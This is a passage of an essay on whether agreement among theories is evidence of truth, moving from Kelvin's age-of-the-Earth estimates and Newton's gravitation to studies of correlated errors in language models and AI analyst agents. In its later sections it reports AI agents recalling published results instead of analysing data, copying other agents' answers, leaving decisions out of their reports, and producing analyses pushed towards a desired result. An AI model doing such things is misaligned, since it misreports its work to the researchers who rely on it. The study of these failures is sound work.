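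Kelvin conceded to Perry that the Earth's heat alone might allow an age of 4 billion years, but he said the Sun still limited it to tens of millions of years. His conclusion now depended on the solar estimate, because the cooling estimate could no longer support it. The solar estimate was also wrong, because it left out nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun. Thomas Chamberlin, an American geologist, came close to this objection in 1899 when he suggested that atoms might be "seats of enormous energies".

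Radioactivity heats rock from within, but allowing for it makes little difference to Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Many accounts nevertheless attribute his error to not knowing about it, and Burchfield writes that its discovery destroyed the basis of his calculations. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat that now leaves the Earth, but most of that heat comes from too deep to matter in Kelvin's model. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the volume of the mantle (the thick layer of rock beneath the crust). If the radioactive elements were spread evenly, that layer would supply about a fortieth of the heat leaving the Earth, and allowing for it would raise Kelvin's 98 million years to about 103 million. According to American Scientist, a careful calculation using the elements' actual distribution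 also leaves his estimate almost unchanged. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that Kelvin's main error was to ignore every way for heat to leave the Earth except conduction.

### Which mistakes were the same mistake?

| Estimate | Result (million years) | What went wrong | Relation to Kelvin's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Earth (Kelvin, 1862) | 98, range 20–400 | Ignored the slow flow of hot rock | His own |
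| Sun's heat (Kelvin, 1862) | Probably under 100 | Ignored nuclear fusion | His own |
| Tides (Kelvin, 1868) | No precise date | Ignored the slow flow of rock | His own |
| Sediment (Phillips) | 96 | Poorly known rates and thicknesses | Came first |
| Sediment (Haughton, 1878) | 153 | Unexplained division by ten | Probably influenced by it |
| Sediment (Wallace) | 28 | Assumed a narrow strip of deposits | Written to fit within it |
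| Sediment (Reade, 1893) | 95 | Poorly known rates and thicknesses | Supported by Geikie's figure, which came from it |
| Ocean salt (Joly, 1899) | 80–90 | Ignored most of the sodium that leaves the sea | New method, similar total |

Two of Kelvin's arguments failed because both left out the slow flow of rock inside the Earth. Flowing rock can carry heat up from the deep interior, which undermines the cooling estimate. It also lets the Earth adjust its shape as its spin slows, so the bulge can't be used to date when the planet solidified. George Darwin had suggested around 1880 that the Earth might yield slightly in this way. Kelvin also assumed throughout that physics had already found every important source of energy, but this caused a serious error only in his estimate for the Sun.

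The mistakes about fusion, sediment and salt were separate from the one about rock and from one another, but each tended to make the estimated age too low. An unknown source of energy lets the Sun shine for longer, and an unnoticed loss of sodium means the sea took longer to reach its present saltiness. When sedimentary rock wears away and settles again, the thickness left to measure is less than the total the rivers carried. Independent theorists who each overlooked something could therefore all get an age that was too low without copying anyone.

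This does not explain why so many results came near 100 million years, especially since the methods dated different events. Kelvin's cooling estimate dated when the crust solidified, Joly's dated the oceans, and Wallace's and Reade's dated the start of the Cambrian. Modern dates put the start of the Cambrian about 540 million years ago, when the Earth was nearly 4 billion years old. Accurate estimates would have differed by a factor of about eight. Perrin's thirteen phenomena, by contrast, all gave values for the same number.

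### Dating by radioactive decay

In 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford suggested that helium trapped in radioactive minerals could show how old they were. Bertram Boltwood, an American chemist, made a similar suggestion about lead in 1907. Uranium decays into lead at a steady rate, so the ratio of lead to uranium in a mineral rises with age. At the rate now known for the most common kind of uranium, one atom of lead for every ten of uranium means the mineral is about 600 million years old, if all the lead came from that decay and none has escaped. The Earth must be older than any mineral in it, so a single crystal reliably dated at more than 100 million years rules out that figure as the Earth's maximum age.

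Burchfield reports that both methods gave ages far greater than most geologists accepted. The methods could expose the error because they relied on radioactive decay, which none of the earlier estimates had used. Uranium's decay rate does not depend on whether heat leaves the Earth by conduction or convection, what powers the Sun, or how fast rivers carry mud. The new methods had weaknesses too, since early workers were unsure of the decay rates and even of the final products, and helium leaks out of minerals. But a leak makes a mineral look too young, so it could not explain ages that seemed too great.

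Even so, many geologists were slow to give up their own methods. Joly at first welcomed radioactive heat because it allowed an age of 100 million years, which Kelvin's later limits had ruled out, but he rejected the longer ages that radioactive dating produced.

### Kelvin's share of the blame

Kelvin wrote all three of the main physical arguments, which makes them the part of this history most like the single-system case. He carried his belief in a rigid Earth from one argument to another, and when Perry weakened the first, Kelvin defended its conclusion with his argument about the Sun. His authority also reached people who had never worked with him, such as Reade, who compared his own result with Kelvin's. Haughton, Wallace and Reade each did their own calculations, but they were not fully separate theorists by the definition used for the island.

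However, Kelvin cannot be responsible for all of the agreement. Phillips's estimate of 96 million years came before Kelvin's, and Joly devised a new method whose result geologists used against Kelvin's later, shorter limits. Without Kelvin, the sediment estimates would probably have varied more, but scientists still wouldn't have known about fusion or about sodium leaving the sea. The probability c of a shared error can be substantial even when several people write the theories, so we can't use this case to measure how much higher c would be with only one author.

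The dissent also came from separate people. Perry showed without new data that Kelvin's limit was unreliable. In 1896 John Goodchild, a museum curator in Edinburgh, used the same kinds of geological evidence as his predecessors to estimate that the Cambrian began just over 700 million years ago. His estimate was about a third too high, but much closer than Reade's 95 million or Wallace's 28 million. Anyone who had judged the estimates by how well they agreed would have discarded his.

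## Whether a unifying theory is surprising when the theorist is very capable

Kelvin's three arguments agreed partly because he carried the same assumptions from one to the next. Isaac Newton also explained many classes of facts by himself, yet his theory of gravitation is Whewell's best example of consilience. Whewell wrote in *Novum Organon Renovatum* that the theory's success in explaining both Kepler's laws and the precession of the equinoxes gave it "a stamp of truth beyond the power of ingenuity to counterfeit". If that is right, a single theorist can produce strong evidence. But Whewell was thinking of human ingenuity, and an AI system may have much more.

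### What Newton could not choose

Johannes Kepler published his three laws of planetary motion decades before Newton's *Principia* (1687). Each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun.

Newton could use Kepler's third law to work out how the sun's pull changes with distance. The pull that holds a planet on a circular orbit is proportional to the planet's distance from the sun divided by the square of its period. Since the square of the period grows as the cube of the distance, the pull must vary as the inverse square of the distance. That left Newton nothing to adjust to fit the other two laws. A planet under such a pull moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is the first law, and any pull directed at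 the sun gives the second.

Whewell notes that nobody before Newton had seen a connection between Kepler's laws. Kepler worked them out from Tycho Brahe's observations and died before Newton was born, so he could not have shaped them to suit Newton's theory of gravitation. It therefore hardly matters that Newton did all the theoretical work. The same is true of two irregularities in the moon's motion that the theory also explained. Whewell records that Ptolemy discovered one and Tycho the other.

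Forster (1988), in *Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics*, reads Whewell as saying that a theory gains support when a quantity measured in one phenomenon connects with quantities measured in others. Newton's theory has many such connections. For example, Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. The cube of 5.2 is 140.6 and the square of 11.86 is 140.7, so the two planets give almost exactly the same value for the strength of the sun's pull.

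Newton failed to unify some facts. The "fits" he attributed to particles of light explained the colours of thin plates but not the fringes at the edges of shadows. Other able mathematicians had trouble with the planets. Followers of Descartes held that whirlpools of matter carried the planets round, but they needed an extra assumption to explain elliptical orbits. Bernoulli proposed that a planet's shape steered it through the stream like a rudder. If great skill were enough to unify any set of facts, these attempts should have gone better.

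Yet Newton's ingenuity did produce some false precision. The moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so the Earth's pull on it should be 1/3,600 of the pull on a stone at the surface. The moon should then fall as far in a minute as a stone falls in a second, which is sixteen feet. Newton's first figures didn't give this result, but better figures do, to within a per cent or so, and anyone can check this from the moon's distance and the length of the month. The *Principia* also works out a more elaborate version of the calculation to nine figures. According to *Newton's two 'Moon-tests'*, the historian Richard Westfall argued that Newton had greatly exaggerated its accuracy by working backwards from a known value. Westfall (1973) wrote that nobody manipulates a fudge factor as effectively as "the master mathematician himself".

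Precession, Whewell's other example, has a similar history. In the late 1740s, the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert found that Newton's explanation of it was "deeply flawed", according to a historian quoted by Conifold, a contributor to an online forum on the history of science. Newton's theory also gave only half the observed motion of the moon's apogee, the point in its orbit farthest from the Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* says that Newton made such unresolved problems hard for all but the most skilled readers to see. Other people solved several of them between the late 1730s and the early 1750s.

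So Whewell's confidence in gravitation was mostly justified, but readers in 1713 had better grounds for accepting some of the theory's agreements with observation than others. They could rely on the match with Kepler's laws because Newton had chosen neither those laws nor the consequences of the inverse-square law. They had to trust Newton when the agreement depended on a long calculation that few people could follow.

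### How surprise supports a theory

Castellani and colleagues put Whewell's idea into mathematical form. They call a theory viable if it agrees with all the data anyone could collect within some stated limits. This lets them count a theory as a success without calling it strictly true, which is useful for Newton's theory of gravity. Smith observes in *Closing the Loop* that by 1887 no scientific theory had passed more extensive or stringent tests than Newton's, and that general relativity was replacing it three decades later.

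Suppose that scientists have data from two very different fields, and somebody finds a unified theory that fits both. If the viable theory is itself unified, at least one unified theory was bound to fit. If it is not, some other unified theory must fit the data collected so far, although it would fail on data still to come. Let p be the probability, before the discovery, that the viable theory is unified. Let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the known data even if the viable theory is not unified. After the discovery,

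probability that the viable theory is unified = p / ( p + s(1 − p) )

The discovery multiplies the odds by 1/s. If s is small, the discovery is surprising unless the viable theory is unified, so it is strong evidence. If s is 1, the discovery leaves the odds unchanged. The formula assumes that a unified theory is equally easy to find whether or not the viable theory is unified.

The quantity 1/s resembles 1/c, the ceiling on agreement with a shared error, but s does not depend on mistakes in reasoning. A system could reason perfectly in every field and still find a wrong unified theory, because one exists that fits the data so far.

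Even if the viable theory is unified, it may not be the unified theory someone has found. If several unified theories fit the data equally well, Castellani and colleagues treat the one found as a random pick from among them, so with two candidates, the one found has a one-half chance of being viable.

In their numerical example, one unified theory and nine others are available, and scientists give the unified one twice the credence of each of the others, so p = 2/11, or about 0.18. With no surprise (s = 1), credence in the unified theory stays at 0.18 after the discovery. If s is 1 in 10, the formula raises it to 0.69. Dividing by 1.05, to allow for the chance that there is a second unified theory, lowers it to 0.66.

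Suppose that s is 1 in 2 and everything else is the same. The formula gives 0.31. A second unified theory is also more likely to exist, so the divisor rises to 1.25, which lowers credence in the theory to about 0.25. The published figure of 0.18 for the case without surprise leaves out this correction, which would lower it to 0.12.

| Chance s that a unified theory would fit anyway | Viable theory is unified | The theory found is viable |
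|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 (0.12 with the correction) |
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1/10 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1/100 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

These numbers are invented, but s can sometimes be calculated. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow found that the known particles fit the pattern of a single larger symmetry, as they would if three of the forces of nature were aspects of one force. Only about 3.2 per cent of the plausible sets of particles would fit such a pattern. Castellani and colleagues calculate that someone who gave this kind of unification a 3 per cent chance beforehand should give it 49 per cent afterwards. They admit that the case could be described without mentioning unification, by saying that the theory restricts which particles we should see. The case is therefore closer than their general argument suggests to Myrvold's account, in which unification counts as evidence only when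 a theory makes facts informative about one another. But the 3.2 per cent comes from the mathematics of the particles, so it would be the same if an AI system had noticed the pattern.

Estimating s is much harder in historical linguistics. One theory links the spread of the Indo-European languages to farming, which expanded from Anatolia. Another links it to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe around 3000 BC. Each connects two great changes in prehistory, and each won many supporters. Castellani and colleagues think these connections should have impressed people less, because the data were so loose that a careful theorist could expect to find some unified story. Scholars had found two, which was itself a reason for caution. Recent genetic studies have made both theories more doubtful and may point to a more complicated history.

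### What a more capable theorist changes

Surprise counts as evidence only if it rests on a sound estimate of which theories are possible. Castellani and colleagues argue that a conspiracy theorist's amazement does not, because the methods for building conspiracy theories are so flexible that s is close to 1.

A scientist could make the same mistake about an AI system. After watching colleagues fail for thirty years to connect the genetics of snails with the geology of their island, she will be astonished when a system does it in an afternoon. Her colleagues may have failed because hardly any unified theories fit the data. But there may also be many that fit and are too long or intricate for people to find, in which case her astonishment is not evidence about whether the system's theory is viable.

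Strictly, s depends on which theories exist, not on who is looking. But when people judge how surprising a theory is, they tend to consider only theories that someone might have come up with. If a system can construct far more elaborate theories than people can, it can also construct more wrong ones, so the s that applies to its discoveries is higher. This need not happen if the theory it finds is as short and rigid as Newton's, because we can then ask how often such a short and rigid theory would fit by luck.

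One way to estimate s is to test the system on data that have no common explanation. Newton's trouble with light was an accidental test of this kind. To run one deliberately, researchers could secretly replace the island's snail data with data from an island that the sea divided at a very different time. If the system still unites the snail and mud data in nine out of ten such trials, s is about 0.9, and credence in the example above would be 0.14 instead of 0.66. If it does so in only one trial out of ten, its success with the real data is much stronger evidence.

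A capable system can also strengthen the case for its theory by searching for rivals and finding none. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue, in what they call the no-alternatives argument, that if scientists have searched seriously for another theory that fits and found none, there are probably few to find, so the theory they have is more likely to be viable.

For example, suppose we know that the viable theory is unified, and that our theory is equally likely to have no unified rival or exactly one. Our theory then has a 75 per cent chance of being the viable one. If a search would find a rival that exists only one time in ten, finding none raises this chance to just 76 per cent. If it would find the rival nine times in ten, finding none raises the chance to 95 per cent. A system's failure to find a second theory is therefore more informative when the system is very capable,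 although its success in finding the first is less so.

But readers usually have only the system's report of the search. If there is one chance in five that the system never searched, or found a rival and left it out, the 95 per cent falls to 89, and if the chance is one in two, it falls to 82. An honest search can also miss rivals systematically, as Kelvin missed nuclear fusion when he looked for the source of the Sun's heat.

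### Facts the system has already met

Whewell wanted the agreement to be "unforeseen and uncontemplated". When a system is trained on the literature of every field, its training data already contains most of the facts its theories explain, so little of the agreement can be uncontemplated. How much this matters depends on whether a theory gains more support from predicting facts than from accommodating them, which means being fitted to facts its maker already knew.

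The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which successful prediction seems to be better evidence than fitting known results. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Getting 99 tosses right by luck is so unlikely that she must have some reliable method, whereas the first person has only repeated results he had already seen.

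Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. If both people then say that the next toss will be tails, we trust them about equally, because the obvious pattern gives us a reason to expect tails whoever is speaking. This suggests that prediction matters mostly as a sign of something else, which outsiders can sometimes check directly.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that we should check whether the theorist has overfitted the data, which means matching the theory to the measurement errors as well as to the facts. If ten measurements lie near a straight line but are scattered around it by small errors, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through every point. It will probably miss an eleventh measurement badly, because it fits the errors. A straight line has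 only two adjustable numbers and misses most of the ten points slightly, but it predicts the eleventh well.

A theorist who has never seen the data cannot have fitted its errors, so a successful prediction is good evidence against overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. *Model Selection* discusses one guard, the Akaike criterion, which scores a model by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter raises the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

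Outsiders can rarely establish which known facts shaped an AI system's theory, so they may have to rely on the system's own report that it predicted something. *State of the field* quotes the view that lying about whether one predicted or accommodated a result is like fabricating data. If a system reports that it predicted the snails' date, readers should not credit it with a prediction unless they know the date was missing from everything it had read.

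Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if a theorist fitted a theory to them than if the theorist predicted them. A theorist who has made a prediction has a motive to adjust the results that test it, but nobody could have adjusted Kepler's laws to fit Newton's theory, because the laws came first. If an AI system also cleans and corrects the data, an old measurement that it read in training may be better evidence than a new one that it processed after stating its theory.

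### A theory with few adjustable parts

The best reply to the worry about training is that a rigid theory resists overfitting no matter who made it or what they had read. We can apply this using the philosopher John Worrall's account, on which a fact's value as evidence depends on whether the theory needed it to fix one of its adjustable parts, not on whether the theorist actually used it. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the fringes it makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes then give the wave theory itself no support, because the theory needed them to fix the wavelength. But once the wavelength is fixed, an experiment with a single slit is a real test of the theory.

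A reader can go through an AI system's theory and count the facts needed to construct it and the other facts it gets right. This does not require access to the theorist's mind or the system's training data. Newton needed Kepler's third law to derive the inverse-square law, but not his first. Vine needed one magnetic stripe boundary to calculate a seafloor spreading rate, and could then test that rate against the other boundaries.

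Counting adjustable parts is an imperfect guide, because some machine-learning models have enough parameters to fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this as "benign" overfitting. A theory with many adjustable parts might therefore be right, but readers would need new data to find out, whereas they can test a rigid theory with data they already have.

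A more serious difficulty for Worrall's test is that a system may try many rigid theories and report only the best, just as it could report only the fields that agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that found high correlations between experiences in infancy and later traits such as nail biting, but made so many comparisons that some high correlations were likely to appear by chance. Each correlation is a simple hypothesis, but the researchers could choose among many. *Model Selection* makes the related point that the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses a model contains.

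However, requiring a theory to get a few more facts right can offset a much longer search. Suppose a wrong theory has a one in ten chance of getting right, by luck, each fact that was not used to build it. Then each additional fact offsets a tenfold increase in the number of theories tried. A system that tries 1,000 wrong theories should find about ten that get two such facts right, but has only about a one in ten chance of finding one that gets four right. If it tries a billion, it has about a one in a thousand chance of finding one that gets twelve right.

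This gives some support to Whewell's remark about ingenuity, even for a theorist far more capable than Newton. But it assumes the facts are fixed and that each could easily have contradicted the theory. If the system can decide which snails to exclude or which correction to apply, a wrong theory might fit each fact nine times in ten. It would then fit all twelve more than a quarter of the time, without any search.

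## How one AI system can make theories agree, and what has been measured

An AI system that handled the data for several fields could choose which snails to exclude, but only experiments can show whether it would tend to make choices that favour agreement. Science does not seem close to the single-system case yet. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. Most trends from before 2023 continued, although some words, such as "underscore", became much more common, and teams of computer scientists in Asia grew faster than before. The range of topics stayed the same in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been narrowing since well before 2022, and in the health and life sciences much of an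 apparent narrowing came from standard passages about licences and contributors' roles. A study of published text could miss a theory that an AI system had proposed and a person had written up. Still, more would probably have changed if one system were already producing most of the theories in several fields.

AI agents can already take a dataset and a question and return a finished analysis. Most of the evidence about false agreement comes from tests of these agents or of the language models they are built on.

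### What a system brings to every field

The published dates for the mud and the snails may agree because researchers made them agree, and a system that learns both fields from this literature will learn that agreement too. Biologists often use a geological date to work out how fast DNA changes, so a snail date based on such a rate is not independent of the geology. Later authors may also drop rates that give odd results, much as nineteenth-century geologists settled on assumptions that kept their estimates within Kelvin's limit on the age of the Earth.

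The AI system's theories would then reproduce the accepted values, including any wrong ones, and its answers would hardly change if someone altered the data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports an extreme case. One task was to find out from a well-known dataset whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. In pilot runs, some AI agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

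In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from different companies to forecast events whose outcomes were already known. For questions settled before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the models' bias varied by subject in much the same way as human forecasters' bias, with a correlation of 0.87, as we would expect if the models had learned human biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five subjects, and the resemblance disappeared for later questions.

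A system may also have learned to prefer certain kinds of answer. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, and then on examples of which answers people prefer. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, examined one common form of this preference training. They gave copies of a model questions with one right and one wrong answer, and calculated the correlation between the copies' errors. The correlation is 0 if one copy's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. Preference training raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model. In a larger one it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68 to 78 per cent. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have made the correlations higher than on other subjects.

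In science, the preference might be for steady rates. The system would then assume that the mud has always settled and the snails' DNA has always changed at today's rates. If both processes were once faster, both dates will be too old, and if they were faster by about the same factor, the dates will agree. The preference would be visible, because theories about quite different things would all have the same form.

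Theories of different things can share a form because the same tool produced them, as well as because the things themselves are alike. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) note that physicists have reason to expect one theory to cover many phenomena, since the same particles and forces underlie them all. They argue that many such reasons don't carry over to machine learning, where researchers adopted one design, the transformer, for language, images and protein folding mainly because it worked. If an AI system gives mud and DNA the same kind of equation, readers should ask whether the facts about mud and DNA required it.

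Choices about how to handle data are harder to see, and they can reverse a result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for one American investment fund. Each agent separately tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it had shrunk by 4.6 per cent. This choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between agents. On another hypothesis, the result was +1.6 or −0.6 per cent a year, depending on whether an agent kept or ignored the sign of a correlation.

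If all the agents had counted shares, their results would have agreed much more closely, and readers could not have told from those results how much depended on that choice. Gao and Xiao saw something similar when they repeated the test with 35 agents running on OpenAI's models instead of Anthropic's. All but one counted shares, and the middle half of the results spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the original agents.

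If a system rejects as contaminated any sample whose date isn't the expected one, the same rule would appear in its code in every field, but perhaps not in its reports. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) call a choice that is in an agent's code but not in its report a "silent decision". They have built a tool that finds such choices by comparing the code with the report.

People also leave some of their decisions unreported. Gao and Xiao later used AI agents to re-examine ten published papers, and found that the choices most able to overturn a conclusion were largely missing from the published text. In five of the papers, the authors claimed that a result was robust, but their own data did not support the claim. Even so, a geologist and a biologist who have never met are less likely to make the same unreported decision than one system that handles both sets of data.

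### What can happen while the system works

A laboratory may ask a system for a unified account of the island, an instruction that favours assumptions that unite the fields. Bertran and colleagues measured how far instructions can shift results, though they tested one hypothesis at a time. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets. Some instructions called the hypothesis implausible, some were neutral, and the most extreme encouraged the agent to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. Between the most sceptical and the most extreme instructions, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on one dataset and by 66 on another. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, without further encouragement, made much less difference.

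Shifts of this size would greatly weaken the evidence in the worked example, where each field agrees with a false date 10% of the time. Adding 34 percentage points raises that rate to 44%. Even if each field always agreed with a true date, its likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 2.3, and the combined ratio for three fields would fall from 729 to about 12. Adding 66 points instead would lower the combined ratio to about 2.3.

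Instructions like these can be detectable, because the conclusion changes with the wording and more of the analyses are unsound. An AI auditor rejected 57 per cent of the analyses produced under the most extreme instructions, compared with 23 per cent under neutral ones. A reward for coherence during training would be harder to detect, because it would not appear in the instructions. The only sign might be theories that fit one another better than they fit the data in their own fields.

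An answer can seem to fit without being right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored 15 recent models on the relevance and correctness of their written answers. Models that scored higher on relevance tended to score lower on correctness. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones, and some did not exist.

Agreement can also come from copying. A system that can see the geological theory while writing the biological one can aim for the same date. Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five highest-rated reports and let them revise their work. Among agents converging on the same measure, the spread of results fell by 80 to 99 per cent. On trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, but 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars, so the agents had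 not necessarily concluded from the reports that one measure was better. In early trials, before Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another, some found and copied other agents' results.

If the system copies, the date it produces second should tend towards the one it produced first. For example, if it writes the geology before the biology, the date from the snails should tend towards the date from the mud. Records of which files the system opened would also help to detect copying, if anyone kept them.

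The system may then judge whether its own theories fit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one model's answers are used as the answer key for marking another's. Each judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A model that marked its own answers this way would give itself full marks. This bias would show up as a gap between the system's verdicts and those of outsiders, widest on the points where the system was wrong.

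Review by other AI agents can catch errors. In Gao and Xiao's study of published papers, agents that checked other agents' code recorded five faults serious enough to stop the work and about 40 other major ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, and the reviewer caught this before any human looked. But AI review was much less useful for settling which method to use. When the 150 agents received written reviews from AI, 42 per cent changed their measure, yet the spread of results barely changed, with 28 per cent moving towards the typical answer and 36 per cent moving away from it. A reviewing agent may therefore notice that another agent has miscalculated the snails' mutation rate but miss that the rate depends on a geological date.

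### How many sources a group of AI systems is worth

Researchers have mostly measured shared error by giving several models the same questions. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models will often agree simply by being right. They then counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. In the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent expected from random choice.

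Models from the same company, or built on the same design, made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. When a Google model and one from a company called Writer both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

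These rates somewhat overstate the models' shared misconceptions, because a question may have one very tempting wrong option, its official answer may be wrong, or models may favor particular answer letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared confident wrong answers in a small sample of 46 science questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for particular letters, though this result depended on one small model.

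A standard formula converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, each with error variance v. The error of their average then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent sources, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

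As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so if r is 0.5, any number of sources counts as at most two independent ones. The correlation r describes how errors go together over many questions. It differs from c, the probability that one shared error is behind a particular agreement, although the ceiling on the likelihood ratio has the similar form 1/c.

Spiro compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. The average correlation was 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent sources. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

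That figure is probably too pessimistic, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no mistake. Two people who answer "50 per cent" to every question will have identical errors, since both are 50 points too high when the event does not happen and 50 points too low when it does. Any two cautious forecasters will have partly correlated errors for the same reason. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5 independent sources. Those correlations come from earlier research, so the comparison is fair only if that research used similar questions and measured errors in the same way.

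Newer models have replaced all three of Spiro's. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat later ones on 113 forecasting questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained in forecasting differed more from the rest. When the researchers looked for the best team of models to make five forecasts, leaving out Grok 4 reduced accuracy far more than leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own. They measured differences between forecasts, not correlations between errors, so the formula does not apply to their results. Their work suggests that being new does not make models independent, though one company's model can still differ from the others.

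Kim and colleagues found some evidence that greater capability makes the problem worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language models traded. Part of their trading corrected the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value. The rest was more closely correlated between more capable models, although the comparison covered only 21 pairs.

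*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models as judges, which resembles asking several AI systems whether a theory fits. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Some questions are hard for everyone, which could make errors coincide, but Kohli estimates that this explains only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Kohli also calculated effective votes, the number of independent votes a panel is worth. On three sets of questions, the models had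 between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes, while human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8.

Other panels give similar results. The largest panel, in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), was worth about two votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. The table also includes Begin and colleagues' comparison of copies of the same model with different models.

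| Study | Sources | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 different models (calculated from 4) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 models from 3 companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | 32 judges | – | 2.0–2.2 |
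| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 models | – | 1.6 |

In *Preference Optimization*, copies of one model shared more errors than different models did. *SynthAVE* shows the same difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Begin and colleagues ran simulated betting markets with 5 to 40 copies of a model, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. None of the markets was more accurate than a single copy. A laboratory that asks 40 copies of one system whether the snails fit the mud should therefore not count their answers as 40 independent opinions.

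### Many analyses from one system

Copies of a model share many errors, but Gao and Xiao's agents still often disagreed. They had to make many choices in turn, and most questions about a market have no single measure that is clearly best. For four of the six hypotheses, the spread between agents was more than three times the uncertainty a typical agent reported. Human analysts disagree in a similar way. In the study Gao and Xiao imitated, 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on shared data, and the differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within each team's work.

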